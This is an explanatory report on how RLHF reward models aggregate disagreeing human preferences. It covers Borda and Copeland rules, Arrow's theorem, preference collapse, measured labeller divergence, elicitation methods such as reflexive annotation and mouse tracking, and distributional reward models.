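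The fitted reward matches each response's average win rate but can be wrong about every pair. In the example, 40% of labellers prefer the empathetic response to the practical one, but the reward predicts 58%. All labellers prefer the empathetic response to the bland one, but the reward predicts 82%. These errors cancel, so the empathetic response's average predicted win rate is 70%, the same as in the labels.

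If the developer never shows the bland response, the practical one has the same 60% majority as the brisk list in the career example. With equal starting probabilities and β at 0.1, the optimal policy again produces the majority's choice, here the practical response, 98% of the time. If the comparisons include the bland response, the optimal policy instead produces the empathetic response about 95% of the time, even though it produces the bland one less than once in a million times.

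Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation above to Zermelo's work, which predates RLHF. They also give a version for unequal sampling, in which each response's score is its average win rate against the responses the developer samples.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can score each response independently. Real datasets often have one label per pair and two responses per prompt, and a neural network has to generalise across similar prompts. Borda count is therefore an idealisation of what a real reward model learns.

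### Copies, majority votes and strategic answers

Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, and these near-copies can change which response has the highest Borda count. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of the empathetic response, and labellers have no preference among the four versions. Each version now beats the other three half the time, the practical response 40% of the time and the bland response every time. Its Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.58, so the practical response wins with an unchanged count of 0.6, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

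Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others in the sample. It requires a measure of similarity, so the developer has to decide when two answers count as the same. The empathetic message and a practical list with a kind opening sentence could be similar by one measure and very different by another.

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This seemingly routine data cleaning changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win. The practical response wins two votes, the empathetic one wins one and the bland one wins none, so the outcome changes and the practical response comes first.

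Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour practical advice pretend to prefer the bland response to the empathetic one, the empathetic response's Borda count drops to 0.4 and the bland one's rises to 0.5. The practical response then wins with its unchanged 0.6. Contractors who see isolated pairs have little reason to do this and would struggle to coordinate, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might manage it.

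No voting rule avoids all such problems. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He required them to respect unanimous preferences and to rank any two options solely by how people rank those two. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator. Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why the bland response could affect how the other two were ranked. A developer who replaced it with another non-dictatorial rule would still have to give up one of Arrow's conditions.

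A reward function can also be too limited to match preferences that everyone shares. In the idealised setting, if everyone prefers one response to another, the fitted reward gives that response a higher score. But Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. The same weights have to fit every comparison, and the best overall fit can reverse a unanimous preference. The proof shows that such cases exist, but doesn't show that they are common. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to reweight the loss that restores agreement with unanimous preferences.

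### Breadth of support and strength of feeling

The empathetic response is a defensible winner in the stress example because no labeller ranks it last, while 40% rank the practical list last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. They also give the standard criticism that it can favour dull responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

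A response's average benefit depends on how strongly people prefer it, which comparisons don't record. Suppose the 60% value the practical response at 10, the empathetic one at 9 and the bland one at 0, while the 40% value the empathetic one at 10, the bland one at 9 and the practical one at 0. The empathetic response then averages 9.4 and the practical one 6. Now suppose the first group values the empathetic response at only 1, and the second group hardly cares, valuing the empathetic response at 2, the bland one at 1 and the practical one at 0. The practical response still averages 6, but the empathetic one averages 1.4. Each group's ranking is the same in both cases, so the labels are too. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit.

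Their Pell Grant example shows how this could do harm. Suppose information about the grant inconveniences each of the 80% of students with high incomes by one point and benefits each of the others by 20 points. Including it helps students by 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out.

In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the options from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equalled its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, the value was twice its number for half of the people and zero for the other half, so the average kept rising smoothly. But the Borda count dropped from about 0.9 to 0.45 at that point, and the fitted reward closely followed it.

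The fitted reward generally still ranks responses by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, independently of the others. Ordinary noise can meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because income affects the value of one response far more than the other. A rule that gave full weight to strong feelings would help the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

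### From a majority to near-certainty

Training the policy then exaggerates the majority's lead, as it did in the career example. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive a formula for two competing responses. If a share p of labellers prefers a response, the optimal policy writes it with probability proportional to

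starting probability × p^(1/β)

They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response, the formula gives these results:

| Share who prefer the response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

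Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a policy trained to maximize reward will always give the response the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this "preference collapse" and notes that it happens even when the reward model captures the 51–49 split accurately, because the information about the minority is lost in the policy.

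A higher β would reduce this effect, but the policy would then keep more of the starting model's faults. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two parts, one for variety and one for closeness to the starting model. When the variety coefficient is 1, responses appear in proportion to the preferences behind them, adjusted for the starting model. When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's data, they found that a setting between this and ordinary training worked best. They suggest that favouring the majority removes some labelling errors, much as a majority vote does.

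Favouring the majority can also serve users better than matching the split in their preferences. Suppose 60% of users want practical advice, 40% want empathy, and the model cannot tell them apart. Always giving practical advice gives 60% of users what they want, while giving practical advice 60% of the time and empathy 40% does so for 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The case for varied answers is stronger when users can ask for several, or when a chatbot would otherwise give millions of people one side of a political question.

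### How often labellers diverge

These examples matter in practice only if labellers often disagree. Most preference datasets cannot show how often they do, because they contain one label per pair or only a combined label. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose prompts come mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four labellers compared each of 10,000 pairs and either rated one response slightly or significantly better or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five labellers scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers turned differences between scores into preferences for 12,000 pairs. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement, which the usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

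The researchers counted preferences as diverging when labellers chose opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This happened for 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Labellers had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why, the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

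| Cause | What labellers may disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether and how to use lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
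| Safety | Whether a request raises safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake is present and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Someone who wants help choosing might prefer the longer response, while someone who wants a quick opinion might prefer the shorter one. The complexity category is close to the idea of situated values, since the right technical level depends on who is asking.

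Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not labelling errors. The table supports this only indirectly, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and the labels. They may, for example, have attributed a disagreement to a large difference in length when something else divided the labellers. The researchers agreed moderately with one another on the categories (Cohen's kappa of 0.58 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect).

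The headline percentages also don't distinguish disagreement between labellers from inconsistency in each labeller's choices. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was consistent with labellers who pick their favoured response 80% of the time. If four such labellers favoured the same response in every pair, they would still be unanimous on only 41% of pairs, ignoring ties. The pairs with significant preferences on both sides are better evidence of real differences, but nobody asked the labellers to judge those pairs a second time.

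### Reward models on divided cases

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when labellers are divided and very different scores when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model learned to predict the combined 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when labellers agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most saw a tie. On diverging pairs the difference was 1.22, and it rose to 1.34 when labellers on both sides had significant preferences.

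Some of this decisiveness is legitimate, because a pair counts as diverging even when three of four labellers choose the same response, and a model that gives that response a 75% chance is right. The stronger evidence is that the size of the gap did not usefully predict whether people agreed. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random diverging pair as more contested than a random agreed pair. Random guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 to 0.49 on HelpSteer2, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. Two larger reward models from other developers scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

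Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better, with the best reaching 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than the Bradley-Terry models. On MultiPref, the better model also predicted which response people preferred as well as the Bradley-Terry model did. The gain is modest, since a model scoring 0.648 still puts a random diverging pair and a random agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time.

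AI judges, which many developers use to evaluate finished chatbots, had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt on MultiPref and found that the judge picked a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones. When labellers were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. It also gave higher scores to responses that covered several readings of an ambiguous prompt than to those that asked what the user meant. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some people think it should, or to ask for clarification before giving advice on stress, could therefore score lower for following its developer's policy.

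### Disagreement with the training labels

A reward model can also contradict the labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model with 435 million parameters that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming data. On 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the response that the labeller had rejected. An earlier version, not trained on this dataset, did so on 43%. Training on the dataset therefore improved agreement with the labellers overall, but on 8% of pairs it reversed a ranking that had matched the labeller's.

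The reward model learned much of what Anthropic intended. After controlling for other features, Revel and colleagues found that it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text, whereas the earlier version had scored harmless text 0.85 points lower. But small changes in style also affected its scores. When another language model reworded a sample of the responses without changing their meaning, the reward model's match with human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and changes in how positive the text sounded made mismatches more likely.

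Some of the 26% may be due to faulty labels. GPT-4 Turbo, which classified the texts for the study, agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. It also rated the two responses as equally helpful and equally harmless in 73% of all pairs. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that the responses in many pairs are hard to tell apart. With only one label per pair, nobody can tell which mismatches came from careless labelling and which from minority views that the reward model overrode.

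Anthropic's data also contain a known piece of hidden context: whether a label came from the helpfulness task or the red-teaming task. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the red-teaming data (the harmlessness model) and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52% of these prompts. The harmlessness model did so on 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model made a trade-off between the two objectives that nobody had chosen. It scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of the jailbreaks and judged helpfulness with 68% accuracy, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model.

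### Missing context

Suppose the two groups in the stress example disagree because one is distressed and the other is calm. If the prompts mentioned the distress, a scalar reward could rank the responses one way for distressed users and the opposite way for calm users. Everyone would then agree within each situation, so the Borda result would do no harm.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can make such reversals. Its dataset has more than 20,000 items, and every pair of responses appears with two contexts that call for opposite choices, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one criterion, the better essay uses nutritional facts and history. Under the other, the better one considers the economic impact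 on the food industry.

Existing models improved when they received the context but sometimes didn't fully use it. After fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model that returns a single reward used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. But the test was easier than real life, because Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the data and designed it so that the right choice would be fairly obvious given the context.

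They also show that the error in a reward gap is at most the sum of two parts, one from misjudging responses within a context and one from misjudging which context applies. Suppose practical advice scores 2 points higher than another response for calm users and 2 points lower for distressed users, and 40% of users are distressed. The average gap is 0.4 in favour of practical advice. A model that scores both responses correctly in each context, but estimates that 60% of users are distressed, produces a gap of 0.4 in favour of the other response. The whole error of 0.8 comes from the wrong estimate of how many users are distressed, and more comparisons between responses would not necessarily correct it.

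Often the context is unavailable. The user may not mention her distress, and the developer may have no right to ask about it. One response then has to serve everyone who sends that prompt, and somebody has to decide how to weigh their interests. A scalar reward can reflect different ways of weighing them, depending on the feedback and the loss function. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that fitting a reward to numerical ratings of benefit by least squares recovers the average benefit, whereas fitting it to comparisons gives the Borda ranking. Averaging ratings, however, assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

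Much of the loss in these examples therefore comes from missing inputs and from pooling people's answers. A developer can address both while still using scalar rewards.

### Cycles and incomparable options

Some preferences do not fit any scalar reward. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The majority prefers A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No reward function can match them, because if r(A) is above r(B) and r(B) is above r(C), then r(A) must be above r(C).

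Here the winner depends on the voting rule. Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs drops the majority with the smallest margin and picks B. In a balanced cycle, where each option beats the next by two to one, all three Borda counts are 0.5 and the fitted rewards are equal. The reward function would then look the same as one fitted to people who had no preference.

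One person can have cyclical preferences too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when the quality that matters most changes from one comparison to another. A labeller might judge two similar answers by accuracy, but two very different ones by tone.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids a scalar reward by working with the comparisons directly. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. With a fixed set of options and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. In the example with 23 voters, where the majority preferences form a cycle, it chooses A 27% of the time, B 64% and C, the Borda winner, 9%. But if one response beats every other by a majority, as the practical one does in the stress example, the lottery always chooses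 it, and the outvoted minority gets no share.

Nash learning also has a better guarantee for average benefit. Let η measure how sharply labellers' choices respond to differences in benefit. According to Halpern and colleagues, when η is large, the best response's average benefit can, in the worst case, be at least about η times the Borda winner's. No rule that gets one comparison from each labeller can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and Nash learning achieves that limit. These are worst-case results. How often cycles occur among real chatbot responses is a separate empirical question.

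A single reward function can also misrepresent options that a labeller finds incomparable. Suppose she thinks neither a sympathetic response nor a practical one is better, and picks each half the time. The developer then fixes a clumsy sentence in the sympathetic response, and she prefers the new version to the old one 90% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the original two responses have equal rewards, so the new version must also beat the practical one 90% of the time. But she may still be torn between them, because the edit barely affects whether she wants sympathy or advice.

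A group of labellers can show the same pattern because its members disagree with each other. If half firmly want sympathy and half firmly want advice, few will change their main choice after the edit. The developer could solve that problem by recording which labellers want which, since each half has an ordinary ranking. Recording more would not help with the torn labeller. She has already told the developer everything about her situation, and no single number for each response fits all three of her answers.

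## Can the labelling task record reasons and context?

Asking more questions could help when labels are ambiguous because nobody asked for the missing information. This was the case for the worker who chose the empathetic response because she was under acute stress, and for the three people who gave the same verdict on a forum post for different reasons. More questions would not help the labeller who is torn between sympathy and advice. Some researchers have asked for the missing information directly. Others let people correct what a model infers from their choices, or track how they read the responses.

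### Asking workers about their background

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of two short texts and explain how their own background affected each judgement. Datasets such as PRISM record facts like age, gender and nationality once per person. The researchers argue that such records leave out which facts mattered for a particular judgement. They call their alternative reflexive annotating, after reflexivity, the social science practice of examining how one's own position affects one's research.

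The task had four steps:

1. Workers stated their ethnicity, their gender and whether they had a disability.
2. They noted how each of these had helped or hindered them, for example at work or in education.
3. They read the two texts in random order and rated the fairness of each.
4. They reread the texts, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, attached one or more parts of their identity to each passage, and wrote a short reason. The form listed 11 parts, including class, religion and native language, and workers could add their own.

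The researchers wrote both texts to provoke judgements about gender. One was a job advert for a secretary that asked for a recent graduate with native English, encouraged women to apply because of their supposed multitasking skills, and mentioned a "male-dominated executive team". The other advertised luxury skincare.

The workers came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and were 19 to 67 years old. Seventeen were white, ten were Black, and nine had a disability. Five workers also gave hour-long interviews. Two researchers separately coded all the answers, then discussed their codes and grouped them into themes. They chose not to calculate how often they agreed, because they regard coding as interpretation. The results therefore show kinds of reasoning that occur, but not how common each is.

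### What the workers wrote

One Black woman linked her criticism of the job advert to her gender and her criticism of the skincare advert to her ethnicity. A fixed demographic record would include her gender and ethnicity but wouldn't show which one mattered for each advert. Other workers reasoned about people unlike themselves. One man who had never faced discrimination when applying for a job said he could easily imagine how it would feel, so his gender alone would have been a poor guide to his reasons.

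Some workers changed their minds. A woman who had rated the job advert "very fair" later noticed that asking for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. An ordinary labelling task would have recorded only her first rating. A developer who wants to predict users' immediate reactions might still be right to use that rating, but her second thoughts would matter more to one who wants considered judgements.

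The extra answers were often ambiguous too. One worker highlighted a word and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", without saying whether she approved. Another complained that the skincare advert could exclude people on lower incomes but tagged the passage with gender instead of class, so a dataset that kept only the tags would misrepresent her reason.

Two women reacted in opposite ways to the phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One felt good because she was unhappy with her skin, and the other took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. Neither that phrase nor the word "exclusive" appears in the advert printed in the paper's appendix, so the workers may have seen a different version. "Fairness" in a skincare advert can also mean pale skin, which makes the word awkwardly ambiguous in a task about fairness as a value.

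The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether questions about identity reveal more than asking "Why?". Arzberger and colleagues designed the opening exercises to prime workers to connect their identity with their judgements. Some workers may have explained their ratings in terms of gender because they had just been writing about it. The form also focused on lasting traits, so the worker under acute stress would have had to add a category for it herself.

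The researchers collected ratings of single texts and say they were not trying to produce data that an algorithm could directly optimise. Nobody has trained a reward model on the results or tested whether such answers would improve a chatbot.

### The burden on workers

The task took 32 minutes on average, ranging from 10 to 67, and paid £9 an hour. In the interviews, one man said that recalling his childhood could be emotional, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing intimate details until she was reassured that Prolific would not pass on her data.

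Some workers wrote very little. One man's whole explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a choice to hold back, though haste or confusion could also explain them. If people write least about the subjects they find most painful, a developer would get the least explanation from the people with the most relevant experience.

### Correcting a model's guesses

The responses a labeller chooses between usually differ in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people see and correct a model's guesses about which difference mattered.

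Their software represents each option as 4,096 numbers. A language model first wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or humour for films. It then compared options on each dimension, and the researchers used these comparisons to locate the dimension within the 4,096 numbers. This gives a short formula for one person's choices:

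P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θ₁₀u₁₀)

Here u₁ is the difference between A and B on the first dimension, and θ₁ is how much the person cares about that dimension.

Suppose two such dimensions, practicality and warmth, described the career advice. The brisk list is one unit more practical than the sympathetic response and one unit less warm. A labeller who chooses the list might value practicality (weights of 1 for practicality and 0 for warmth), dislike warmth (0 and −1), or do both half as strongly (0.5 and −0.5). All three explanations predict a 73% chance of choosing the list. Their predictions differ when she compares two equally practical responses, one of them a unit warmer. Her chance of choosing the warmer response is 50% under the first explanation, 27% under the second and 38% under the third. If she can tell the model that she has nothing against warmth, that information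 rules out the second and third.

In the experiments, participants made 20 choices. After each one, some of them saw three statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could confirm or remove each statement, and another could change its strength on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a set of target weights, written θ̄, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

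(μ/2) × sum of (θₖ − θ̄ₖ)² over the ten dimensions

A larger μ keeps the fitted weights closer to what the person said, and a μ of zero ignores the corrections.

Two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films, tested how well the fitted weights predicted choices not used to fit them. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first row compares the ten named dimensions with ten random ones, and the other rows show the change from adding the corrections to the named dimensions.

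| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use named dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Let people confirm or remove statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Let people change the strength of statements | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant. The largest came from limiting the model to sensible dimensions, which requires no extra work from the labeller. Corrections helped in three of the four cases, and learning curves suggest that they help most when the model has been trained on only a few choices.

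The film result also shows why people's approval is a poor test of such a system. Confirming or removing statements did not improve predictions, but participants clearly preferred the resulting description of their tastes to one made without their corrections. They may have liked it partly because it repeated what they had just told the model.

Participants also couldn't use the corrections to record their situation. They said which film they would rather watch "right now", but the statements described general tastes, such as loving humour. They could adjust only the three statements shown, using preset answers, so nobody could add "because I'm tired". When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to chatbot responses, without human participants, the named dimensions accounted for only 6% of the variation between options, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

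### Tracking how people read

Labellers also leave clues without answering extra questions. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Each of 300 people judged ten pairs, which gave three labels per pair.

People reread some of the text in 54% of trials. They reread the response they chose in 38% of trials and the rejected one in 25%. They skipped more words in rejected responses (an average of 22, compared with 16 in chosen ones), mostly towards the end. In the career example, the suggestions in the sympathetic response come after half a page of sympathy. A labeller who stopped halfway would reject it without seeing its advice, and her label would look the same as one based on the whole response.

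Labellers who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315. These differences are statistically significant but small, and the tests don't appear to account for each person having judged ten pairs.

Reading data can flag a difficult choice but can't explain why it was difficult. A labeller might go back and forth between responses because she is torn, finds them confusing, or is being careful. de Langis and colleagues suggest using repeated rereading as a sign of low confidence, though this fits poorly with their finding that rereading accompanies agreement. They leave training a reward model on the data to future work. In a pilot, 20 of 68 survey respondents mentioned the mouse tracking, and seven of them complained, mainly that it slowed them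 down.

### Cheaper changes

A developer can learn a good deal from small changes to an ordinary labelling task. Each one catches some faults and misses others.

| Change | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat an item later | Answers with no settled view behind them | A consistent misreading of the question |
| Repeat it in different words | Answers that depend on the wording | A bias that both wordings share |
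| Offer "no preference" and "it depends" | Indifference, and missing context that the labeller notices | Context she takes for granted |
| Ask for a written reason | Different reasons for the same choice | Influences she isn't aware of |
| Check reading instead of agreement | Carelessness | Careful answers from people with no view |

Repeating some items is more useful for assessing the questions than for assessing individual labellers. If 5% of a labeller's 200 items are repeats, she sees ten. Someone answering at random has a 17% chance of matching at least seven of her earlier answers, while someone who picks her favoured response 80% of the time has about a 40% chance of matching fewer than seven. Ten repeats are therefore too few to decide whom to exclude. But 100 such labellers would supply 1,000 repeats, enough to show, for example, whether judgements of tone are less stable than judgements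 of accuracy.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording items to test for constructed preferences, but this test needs exact repeats as a baseline. If people change their answers on 45% of reworded items and 32% of exact repeats, only about 13 percentage points of the change can be due to the wording. The developer should keep the order of the responses the same in this comparison and can test the effect of order separately. Somebody also has to decide whether two wordings are equivalent, which proved difficult with the prompts about nuclear reactors.

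**"No preference" and "it depends".** Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers. The "no preference" answers in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study could have come from people who saw no difference or from people who needed to know more. A separate "it depends" option would distinguish them, especially with a follow-up question. In the career example, the labeller could write that her choice depends on whether the user has just lost a job, then pick a response for each case. The developer could store two labels, each with its circumstance added to the prompt, and an ordinary scalar reward can learn from these. The option would not help with the stressed worker, who was judging an answer to her own question and had no reason to think anything was missing. Tired labellers could also choose "it depends" to avoid deciding, so the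 developer should check whether anyone uses it for almost every item.

Asking labellers to explain each choice in a sentence can show that two of them read "helpful" differently, which repeated items can't detect. A menu of reasons is cheaper but easy to design badly. For example, de Langis and colleagues asked which response was more helpful, then offered "More Helpful" as a possible reason. Arzberger and colleagues cite research in which written reasons improved data quality, but that research concerned text classification, not reward models.

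People can also invent reasons after choosing. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared AI-written texts and the researchers secretly swapped each person's choice four times. Thirty-nine people noticed none of the swaps. Some justified the response they had rejected, some gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and others gave reasons vague enough to fit either response. The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend a choice they didn't make, but not how often they invent reasons for choices they did make. A developer can test a stated reason against later behaviour. For example, someone who says she chose the brisk list because it was short should usually prefer shorter answers to similar requests.

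**Quality control that allows disagreement.** When the task asks for people's own views, the developer can test attention with questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the labeller's values. de Langis and colleagues suggest comprehension questions about the end of each response. The developer could also include pairs in which one response is plainly broken, such as one that only repeats the prompt. Labellers who pass these checks stay in the dataset even if they always side with the minority. Excluding people for skimming would be harder to justify, because labellers who agreed looked at 58% of the words and those who disagreed looked at 57%.

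### Cost, privacy and missing context

At £9 an hour, the 32-minute fairness task cost about £4.80 per worker, or £2.40 per text. Workers in the mouse-tracking study were paid 30 cents per pair, so one fairness judgement with a full explanation cost about as much as ten comparisons. For the same money, researchers could collect ten labels on one pair to see how people divide, or one long explanation that might show why someone took a particular side.

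The price is not prohibitive at scale. Anthropic's three early batches contained about 162,000 comparisons. At £2.40 each, wages would total about £390,000, similar to the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a typical data contract. The work would take about 43,000 hours, although workers would need to do the opening exercises only once. Arzberger and colleagues propose reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex questions.

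Privacy is a harder problem than wages. Ethnicity, religion and disability are sensitive, and Arzberger and colleagues warn that someone could identify a worker by combining several seemingly harmless details. Only one of their 30 participants reported a mixed ethnicity, so that detail alone is enough to pick out all of that person's responses in the sample. Asking labellers what their choice depends on would often be safer than asking who they are. For example, a labeller comparing career advice might write, "I would want sympathy if I had just been fired." This reveals little about her and is more useful for judging the advice than her age or ethnicity.

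No form can list everything that might affect a judgement. In early trials of the fairness task, letting people define their identity entirely for themselves risked overwhelming them. But a form only needs to cover the facts that change people's choices. A developer can look for these by checking whether recording a fact makes new labels easier to predict.

Recording a fact about labellers helps only if the chatbot also knows that fact about the user. Labellers might report whether they are in distress, for example, but a user who asks for advice on stress may not say whether she is. The chatbot must then ask her or choose a response without knowing.

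## Can a reward model represent disagreement?

When it is unclear whether a user is in distress, a chatbot could still use the fact that people disagree about the best response. Several methods represent this disagreement by replacing the single reward with a distribution of possible rewards or a set of reward functions. These methods make different assumptions about how people disagree and require different labels.

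### A mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in the same paper as their Borda result. The reward model outputs a distribution of rewards for each response. One version uses a normal distribution (a bell curve), defined by its mean μ and variance σ². The other uses a categorical distribution, which divides the range of rewards into intervals and gives each a probability.

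Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons. Training makes it likely that a reward drawn for the chosen response will exceed one drawn for the rejected response. If the draws are independent and normal,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A single pair is not enough to estimate the variance, because a 60% majority fits both a small gap between means with little spread and a large gap with a lot of spread. Comparisons with other responses can help. Suppose a response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. It wins 26% of the time against a better response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and 74% of the time against a worse one with a mean of −2 and the same standard deviation of 1. If its own standard deviation were only 1, it would win 8% and 92% of the time. The model therefore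 assigns a wide distribution to a response that wins unexpectedly often against better responses and loses unexpectedly often to worse ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's combined data without telling the model which task each label came from. The method still detected this hidden context, showing high uncertainty where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. They also measured r², the share of the variation in reward that the responses explain. A low r² suggests that something missing from the input affects people's judgements.

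Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the spread of scores to rate responses cautiously. Suppose a detailed answer to a jailbreak prompt is worth 4 to someone judging helpfulness and −3 to someone judging harm, while a refusal is worth 0 to both. The harmful answer has the higher average, 0.5, but its lowest score is −3, so ranking responses by their lowest score favours the refusal. They report that this kind of cautious scoring greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak. This result is about the reward model's rankings, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

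Separate distributions for each response leave out how people's judgements of different responses are related. Suppose half of all labellers value practical advice at 10 and the rest at 0, and the same is true of empathetic advice. The two distributions are the same whether one half likes both kinds of advice, in which case nobody prefers one to the other, or each half likes only one kind, in which case everybody has a strong preference.

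### Quantiles

A bell curve has only one peak, so it fits badly when some people love a response and others hate it. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, estimates a series of quantiles instead. The 10% quantile, for example, is the score that 10% of ratings fall below. To learn the quantile τ, the model minimises a lopsided penalty:

τ × error if the estimate is too low, (1 − τ) × error if it is too high

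For the 10% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for an estimate one point too high and 0.1 for an estimate one point too low. The average penalty is smallest when about a tenth of the scores lie below the estimate. Enough quantiles can represent a distribution with several peaks.

This method needs numerical scores, not just comparisons. Dorka used eight datasets with scores for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code readability, and estimated 19 quantiles for each attribute, from 5% to 95%. A second network takes the prompt as input and assigns a weight to each attribute. The final reward distribution is the weighted average of the attributes' values at each quantile.

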